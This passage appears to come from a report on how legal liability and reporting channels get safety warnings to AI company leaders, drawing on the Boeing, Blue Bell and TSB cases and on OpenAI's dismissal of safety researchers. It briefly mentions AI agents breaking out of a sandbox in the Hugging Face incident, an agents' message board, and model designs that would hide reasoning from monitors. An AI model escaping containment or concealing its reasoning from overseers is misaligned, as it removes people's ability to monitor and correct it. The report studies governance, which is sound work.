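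An executive who receives no reports should therefore be worried. The study can't show that the reports prevented lawsuits, because a well-run company may both encourage reports and break fewer laws. Hotline reports also tend to concern misconduct and personnel disputes, which are easier to recognise than a fault in a sandbox.

OpenAI's channel for raising concerns used to handle technical ones badly. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) sent some categories of complaint to the board's audit committee, but it sent concerns about business or policy choices, including product launches, to the teams responsible for the subject. An engineer who thought a launch was unsafe could have ended up complaining to the people preparing it.

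OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated 12 January 2026, explicitly covers the safety of the company's technology, allows anonymous reports and forbids retaliation. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, found that safety concerns now have their own category and a review that may reach the board's Safety and Security Committee. Staff who report concerns should receive an acknowledgement within two business days and an update within 30 days. OpenAI also promises to check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after it closes a case.

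That check could reassure employees who fear retaliation, but the policy does less for those who think speaking up is futile. The two employees who emailed top executives about weak monitoring reached them easily but, by their account, saw no new security measures.

### Three dismissals

In the week of 28 September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted by Hindustan Times, gives both sides. OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research. A week before the dismissals, security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to disappear.

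OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement on 9 October, which Financial Express printed in full, its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described publicly. They also wrote that OpenAI never dismisses people for raising concerns. A spokeswoman said that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

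The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company, and that OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to reporters. The three give different accounts of what they were doing:

- Korbak worked with METR on its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. METR had hired Greenblatt to help, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's internal Slack as well as on Signal.
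- Balesni was arguing against new model designs that would hide more of a model's reasoning from people. He says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss this with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal he shared.
- Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she says she had asked the IT department to remove it. She opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported this at once. The spokeswoman said that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself.

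OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were fair. A company is entitled to protect its designs, and someone can raise a genuine safety concern and also break a confidentiality rule. Balesni had also discussed his concerns with a senior executive and a board member before he lost his job.

The dismissals could affect what executives hear, whichever account is right. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside organisations. He has an interest in saying so, but employees who can't tell which conversations OpenAI permits have a good reason to avoid them all. He wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. Such rules would take little effort to write and would make real breaches easier to prove.

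The researchers may have little legal protection. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock, a policy specialist at the legal research group LawAI, said that California protects employees who report to the government or within their company, but not those who go to private organisations. On 29 October twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. They also asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal, and requested answers by 13 November.

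### Outside evaluators inside the company

The dispute arose partly because AI companies have started to let outside researchers examine their work. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research six days of access. Hindustan Times reports that Glaese wanted to keep them from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak warned that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI later ran a pilot in which researchers from both organisations worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR says OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share.

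Anthropic went further in its agreement with METR, promising "employee-like access" to offices, computers, internal tools and systems. It also told its employees to share information with METR, except for certain categories it thought especially likely to leak, such as model architectures.

Embedded evaluators could make up for the weakness that worried Schuett most, since they know AI systems much better than most auditors. They can also talk to engineers directly, without waiting for reports to come up through management. But the company decides what they see and how long they stay. An internal audit team would have a board-approved plan and the right to report to the board, and neither appears in the published descriptions of embedded evaluators.

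Anthropic's exclusion of model designs is understandable, because rivals would pay a great deal for them. But the exclusion also covers the subject Balesni had raised at OpenAI, so evaluators could confirm that a company's reasoning monitors work well today without learning that its next model will write down much less of its reasoning.

Redactions matter less for oversight if they apply only to the public version of the evaluators' findings. A company's directors already have access to its secrets, so they could ask for the full findings and a list of what the evaluators were not allowed to see.

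## Whether legal responsibility makes leaders look for problems

Directors can ask for an evaluator's full findings, but they have a reason not to if the law punishes only leaders who knew about a danger. Rickover implied as much when he complained about executives who avoided details. Lawmakers and judges have tried to remove that reason by making leaders responsible for having a way to find out about dangers.

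### The value of not knowing

Suppose a chief executive is deciding whether to order an independent check of the company's sandboxes. The figures here are invented and cover only the executive's personal costs.

1. There is a 10% chance that the sandboxes have a serious hidden fault. An unrepaired fault leads to a breach half the time, so the chance of a breach is 5% if nobody looks.
2. The check finds any fault. It delays a release, which costs the executive $10,000 in lost bonus.
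3. Repairing a fault causes a longer delay and costs another $80,000. Since there is a fault only 10% of the time, the expected cost of repair is $8,000.
4. An executive whom the law holds responsible for a breach pays $1 million.

| What the executive does | Expected cost if the law punishes only those who knew | Expected cost if it also punishes those who had no way of knowing |
|---|---|---|
| Does not look | $0 | $50,000 |
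| Looks and repairs any fault | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| Looks and ignores any fault | $60,000 | $60,000 |

A selfish executive will not look for problems if the law punishes leaders only for the ones they knew about. Extending punishment to leaders who had no way of knowing makes looking for problems and fixing them the choice that serves the executive best.

The $50,000 figure holds only if courts penalize every breach. If they penalized only one breach in three, not looking would cost about $17,000 and would again be cheaper than looking. The two options cost the same when courts penalize 36% of breaches. If an insurer pays the penalty, the executive has no financial reason to look. Real executives also care about their reputations and the people they might harm, so many would order the check anyway. Many courts also treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but someone has to prove that the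 ignorance was deliberate.

### Delaware's duty of oversight

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware courts decide what duties directors owe those companies. In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), the state's Supreme Court held that directors did not have to set up a system to look for wrongdoing they had no reason to suspect. This came close to making directors liable only for wrongdoing they knew about.

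In *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company whose staff had made illegal payments to doctors, Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to ensure that the company has a reporting system. This became the duty of oversight. The Delaware Supreme Court confirmed it in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and held that directors breach it if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. The directors in *Stone* won because their bank had a reasonable system, even though its staff had failed to report suspicious transactions.

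For years, few claims got past an early motion to dismiss, but the one in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) did. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The board had no committee for food safety and no schedule for discussing it. The law firm Troutman Pepper noted that managers had given directors only the favourable news. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the claim to proceed, reasoning that food safety was one of the most central issues for a company that sold only ice cream.

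These cases concerned directors, but in January 2023 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that officers owe a similar duty, in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's. McCarter & English's *The Court of Chancery Finds That Non-Director Officers Have Oversight Duties* explains that the defendant, David Fairhurst, had been the company's global head of personnel, whose job was to provide a safe and respectful workplace. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) connects this duty to delegation, because directors can get relevant information in time only if the officers who run the company pass it on. By the same reasoning, a head of safety or security at an AI company could be liable for consciously ignoring a warning in their own area.

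The court dismissed the McDonald's shareholders' case on 1 March, five weeks after it had recognised the officers' duty, according to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald’s Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023).

### What Boeing's directors did not ask

The most detailed of these cases concerned the Boeing 737 MAX. One of the planes crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Shareholders sued Boeing's directors for failing to oversee safety. *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), the opinion by Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn, sets out their allegations. She had to accept specific allegations as true at that stage of the case, and no trial ever tested them.

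According to the complaint, the board approved the aircraft in August 2011 and gave the chief executive full authority over its final specifications, without requiring him to come back to the directors. Three people who attended the meeting said no director had asked whether larger engines would affect safety. The table compares what the court looked for with what the shareholders alleged.

| What the court looked for | What shareholders alleged at Boeing |
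|---|---|
| A committee responsible for safety | None of the board's five committees had this task. The audit committee never discussed the safety of the 737 MAX between its development and its grounding |
| Regular time at meetings | Safety was not a regular agenda item. The board's first call after the Indonesian crash was optional and left no minutes |
| Regular reports from managers | The chief executive wrote when he chose to, mostly about production, deliveries and press coverage |
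| Bad news as well as good | Managers told directors that the aircraft was safe. They did not pass on an internal finding that the software could cause a catastrophe if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond |
| A way for employees' concerns to reach directors | Middle managers handled complaints through an internal safety board that had no link to the directors |

Some employees had tried to warn managers about safety. In the summer of 2018, an experienced engineer at the factory wrote to the head of the 737 programme that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing aircraft. He told a manager that the military had shut down operations over lesser safety problems. The manager answered, "The military isn't a profit making organization." Some complaints like this reached senior managers, but none reached the board.

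After the first crash, the US aviation regulator estimated that the existing fleet would have one fatal crash every two to three years unless Boeing changed the software. Boeing's own analysis was consistent with this estimate. At a two-day meeting in December, the directors set aside five minutes for a legal memo that included the crash. In February they postponed any investigation of their own. They first discussed the software critically in April, after the second crash, when they spent two and a quarter hours on the aircraft. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, later acknowledged that better information would have supported grounding the aircraft soon after the first crash.

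Zurn allowed the main claim against Boeing's directors to proceed but dismissed the claim against its officers because the shareholders had not shown that the board was unfit to pursue it. Muilenburg remained a defendant because he had also been a director, but the case went ahead without other officers, such as the chief engineer.

Boeing's directors settled in November 2021 for $237.5 million. Insurers paid the money to Boeing, covering about 1% of the more than $20 billion it had lost over the crashes (Bloomberg Law, *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement*, 2021). Boeing also agreed to create an ombudsman programme for employees' concerns (The D&O Diary, *Boeing Air Crash Derivative Lawsuit Settles for $237.5 Million*, 2021) and to add a director with experience in aviation or safety (FOX 13 Seattle, *Judge approves $237.5M Boeing settlement with investors over 737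 Max*).

The crashes and the worldwide grounding, rather than the law, probably prompted the most important change at Boeing. The board set up its first committee on aircraft safety on 4 April 2019, more than seven months before shareholders filed the first complaint arguing that the board could not fairly decide whether to sue. If the duty of oversight prevents accidents, it probably does so at other companies, whose lawyers read the court's opinion and tell directors to start asking about safety.

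### Why most oversight claims fail

Allen himself called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. One reason is that the claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to sue. Shareholders can take over only if they describe specific facts suggesting that the directors can't judge the matter fairly, for instance because most of them are likely to be liable themselves. Shareholders must do this before they can question witnesses or demand documents through the lawsuit.

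Shareholder lawsuits over failed oversight usually begin with a request to inspect the company's records under a separate law. K&L Gates' *Approval of US$237.5 Million Settlement in Boeing Derivative Action* (2022) credits such a request with supplying the facts in that case. In 2025 Delaware narrowed the right to inspect records, mainly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers, so future shareholders may see fewer emails like those that helped the Boeing plaintiffs.

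The other reason is that shareholders have to show bad faith, which means showing that the director knew they were neglecting their duty. A director who was only careless, slow or badly informed has not breached it. Courts also refuse to infer from a disaster alone that the company's controls were poor and the board knew it.

Boeing's shareholders met this standard partly because of two emails from director Arthur Collins. Five days after the second crash, he proposed devoting an entire board meeting to quality and safety. In a later email, he recalled that another company's board he had served on began every meeting with those topics. Zurn treated the emails as evidence that Boeing's directors knew they should have been receiving safety information.

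In practice, a modest effort protects directors. A board with a safety committee that meets every quarter and reads optimistic summaries has a reporting system, even if it's a bad one. Delaware law therefore gives directors a strong reason to set up a committee but a much weaker one to check whether the committee's information is accurate. In the sandbox example, an executive who ordered a cheap, superficial check would probably avoid the penalty.

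### Which AI companies Delaware law reaches

OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, whose directors weigh a public purpose against profit. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is an ordinary Delaware corporation. SpaceX, which owns xAI, is incorporated in Texas, and Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State, so those states' laws govern their directors' duties. Delaware law does not apply to the Chinese developers.

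A shareholder in OpenAI would find it hard to claim that the directors had no reporting system, because the board has a Safety and Security Committee. The shareholder would instead have to show that the directors saw warnings and consciously ignored them. That would be difficult on the public record, because the warnings staff reportedly gave the board before the Hugging Face break-in were mostly about spying and leaks.

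Directors owe the duty of oversight to their own company, so Hugging Face and the Australian government could not sue OpenAI's board for breaching it, though they might have other claims. A break-in that does great harm to outsiders but costs the developer little would leave its shareholders little to recover. Investors in a private AI company may also want it to move fast.

New AI laws could make these claims somewhat easier. Zurn emphasised that aircraft safety was essential to Boeing's business and subject to outside regulation, as food safety was at Blue Bell. Until recently, hardly any laws covered how AI companies contained their models. Once laws cover this, directors will find it harder to argue that containment was a technical detail they could leave to managers.

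### A British executive and a supplier's letter

Britain holds bank executives to a stricter standard. In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards complained that senior bankers had avoided responsibility by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016, each senior executive has a written statement of their responsibilities. Senior managers must take reasonable steps to delegate to an appropriate person, to oversee the delegated work effectively, and to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulation.

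Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer of the bank TSB, broke the compliance rule. TSB was moving 5.2 million customers to a new computer system built by SABIS, a sister company whose Spanish arm Abarca had once run. SABIS in turn depended on 85 other suppliers. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) describes how assurances about the system reached TSB's board:

1. On 4 April 2018, less than three weeks before the move, SABIS asked its four most critical suppliers to confirm that they were ready. Three replied within a day and the fourth on 10 April. All but one mentioned tests or tasks that were still unfinished.
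2. On 5 April SABIS wrote to Abarca. It acknowledged that some tests remained but felt "comfortable" that they would reveal no cause for concern.
3. On 17 April Abarca told the board in one paragraph that SABIS was prepared, adding, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon."
4. The board papers did not include SABIS's letter. TSB decided the next day to go ahead.

The data moved successfully, but many customers could not use online, mobile or telephone banking, and all 550 branches had problems. Some of the trouble lasted for months.

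The suppliers' doubts were lost in stages, as March and Simon described. They were visible in the suppliers' replies, became a sentence of reassurance in SABIS's letter, and were not mentioned in Abarca's paragraph. He did not ask whether SABIS had examined the replies critically, or request an updated letter after the remaining tests. There were other reasons to ask, because services that TSB had already moved were having faults, and in October 2017 the chief risk officer had warned the board in a report that TSB still did not understand its full exposure to SABIS and its suppliers.

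The regulator fined Abarca £116,600, 15% of his annual income, for relying on a supplier's assurance without investigating or challenging it. It reduced the fine to £81,620 because he settled early. It did not accuse him of bad faith. Abarca had been instrumental in postponing an earlier date for the move, and the regulator accepted that he had always intended to wait until the bank was ready. A Delaware court would probably not have found a breach of the duty of oversight on the same facts.

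Anthropic's evaluations in 2026 had a similar weakness, since another organisation ran the test environment and left internet access open by mistake. Under a rule like Britain's, the responsible executive would have had to show what they had done to check that the environment was sealed. A contract requiring a sealed environment would not have been enough. The Prudential Regulation Authority rejected that defence in Abarca's case, even though the suppliers' contracts complied with its rules.

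### Whether the British regime works

Official evidence is favourable but relies heavily on banks' accounts of themselves. In its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), the Prudential Regulation Authority reported that about 95% of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved individual behaviour. However, the firms were answering their own supervisor. Banks also changed in many other ways after the financial crisis, so the regime's effect is difficult to isolate.

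Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* cites 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022, but few have led to a public fine. An executive who estimated the risk from published cases alone might conclude it was low. Investigations could still deter people, because even one that ends without a fine can take years and damage a career. Macfarlanes also notes that the Abarca case left open whether a senior manager could be liable for misconduct by subordinates.

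One of the few fines punished a leader for how he treated a warning. In 2018 British regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter that raised concerns about a colleague. Such a fine also protects people who send warnings.

The industry's main objection is the cost of keeping responsibility statements up to date, certifying staff and obtaining approval for new appointments. In 2025 the British government and its regulators proposed reforms intended to halve this burden. The proposals kept the principle of personal responsibility, which suggests that the government and regulators saw the administration as the problem.

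AI companies would also have to adapt the regime to their shorter cycles. TSB spent more than two years planning its move, and Abarca kept the same job throughout. At OpenAI, where leadership of the internal safety group rotates every year, a statement of responsibilities could be out of date within months. But a company required to name the person responsible for containment would at least notice if nobody was.

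### What AI rules require leaders to hear

AI-specific rules contain little about what information must reach executives and directors. Most concern what a company must publish or tell the government.

| Rule | What must reach leaders | How often | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Anonymous employee reports of serious dangers, with the company's responses | At least every quarter | The attorney general, for publication and incident reporting. Employees can sue over the whistleblower rules |
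| Safety commitment 8 of the EU's code for general-purpose AI | An assessment of whether the company's risk processes are adequate | No fixed interval | The European Commission enforces the underlying AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary |
| New York's RAISE Act, in effect from January 2027 | Mainly reports to the state rather than to directors | Within 72 hours of a safety incident | The state's attorney general |
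| White House accord of September 2026 | Matters that a board committee and an outside auditor take up | Up to each company | Nobody. The accord is voluntary |

SB 53 comes closest to addressing warnings that never reach leaders. Large developers must give certain employees an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports and responses with officers and directors. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company does not have to share it with that person. Developers must also describe how their internal governance puts their published safety rules into practice.

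OpenAI's directors would probably not have learned of the first sighting of the agents' message board through this channel. It is for employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, and it covers breaches of the law itself and dangers that could lead to a catastrophe, such as more than 50 deaths. In May 2026 the message board looked far less serious than that. Timing is also a problem, because a report that arrives at a random point in the quarter waits about six weeks on average, and only 46 days passed between the sighting and the Hugging Face break-in. The law allows a company to report more often but does not require it.

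The EU commitment is broader because it covers the company's risk processes as a whole. According to Gomez and colleagues, a company that signs the code must decide and document who assesses these processes, and must report the results to its board or an equivalent body. It may use its own staff or outsiders. Directors who received such a report could not easily claim later that they had not been told of a weakness it described. But a company could satisfy the commitment with a reassuring assessment by people who depend on its executives, and the board would then be little better informed than Boeing's.

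Illinois's SB 315 relies on audits, which can inform directors only if they receive the auditor's full findings. New York's 72-hour deadline may inform executives indirectly, because a company that has to notify the state so quickly needs somebody senior to approve the notice, and that person will then know about the incident within three days. However, the deadline does not help executives learn of warning signs that staff have not yet recognised as an incident.

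The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). These are close to what Boeing's board lacked. If a company keeps its promise, its directors will start to receive warnings, which are legally risky to ignore under Delaware law. The accord is voluntary, but it could therefore have legal consequences that its text does not mention.

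Neither California nor New York makes individual executives pay when a company breaks the state's safety rules. The company pays the fine, which in California is at most $1 million per violation. That would hardly affect OpenAI's decision about a release date, since its annual revenue is in the tens of billions of dollars. Abarca's fine was much smaller, but he faced losing more than a tenth of his own annual income.

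### Paperwork and unwritten warnings

Critics of personal liability argue that it makes leaders document their caution instead of exercising it. TSB's move supports their argument. Before the decision, two years after the Senior Managers Regime began, members of the executive committee signed attestations about their own areas, and the risk and internal audit departments gave written opinions. Despite this paperwork, the board did not see the one letter that mentioned unfinished tests.

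Lawyers' advice after the Boeing decision also focused on records. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) said the importance of documenting oversight was perhaps an even greater lesson for litigation than that of oversight itself. Zurn, however, gave little weight to Boeing board slides that called safety an "enduring value", because the discussions were about production and revenue. A board could follow the lawyers' advice in a similar way, by adding the word "safety" to its minutes.

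A more serious worry is that people will stop putting warnings in writing. In his emails, Collins urged Boeing's board to take safety more seriously, and those emails became evidence that the board had failed. A cautious lawyer might have advised him to call instead. An engineer at an AI company might similarly hesitate to write that a sandbox is unsafe if the message could later get a manager fired.

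Keeping no record also carries legal risk. Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) quotes Zurn's view that a court can reasonably infer that helpful information missing from the company's records "does not exist". Directors who discuss safety only by telephone may therefore be unable to prove it. A file of difficult questions to SABIS would also have protected Abarca better. Leaving no record most benefits a leader who intends to ignore a warning. Under both systems, a leader who receives a warning and deals with it is safer with a record.

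Making leaders legally responsible does not remove an employee's fear of reporting a problem. The clearest evidence of how this fear affects reporting comes from Danish air traffic control. Controllers used to risk punishment if they reported their own mistakes. In 2001 Denmark changed the law to keep their reports confidential and to protect them from prosecution and discipline if they reported within 72 hours. Controllers who failed to report an incident could still face a penalty. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (Global Aviation Information Network, 2004), the number of reports rose from 15 in the year before the change to 980 in the first year after it.

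The rise from 15 to 980 reports is large enough to suggest that fear of punishment had been suppressing most reports. But Denmark introduced confidentiality, protection and the duty to report together, so nobody can say which mattered most. The number of reports also doesn't measure safety, and the controllers were reporting on their own work, not warning an executive about someone else's.

Lawmakers could apply the same distinction to AI companies by protecting engineers who promptly report faults, even ones they caused, and penalising executives who have no working system for receiving those reports. Denmark's protection did not cover accidents or sabotage, so the authorities could still prosecute the worst cases.
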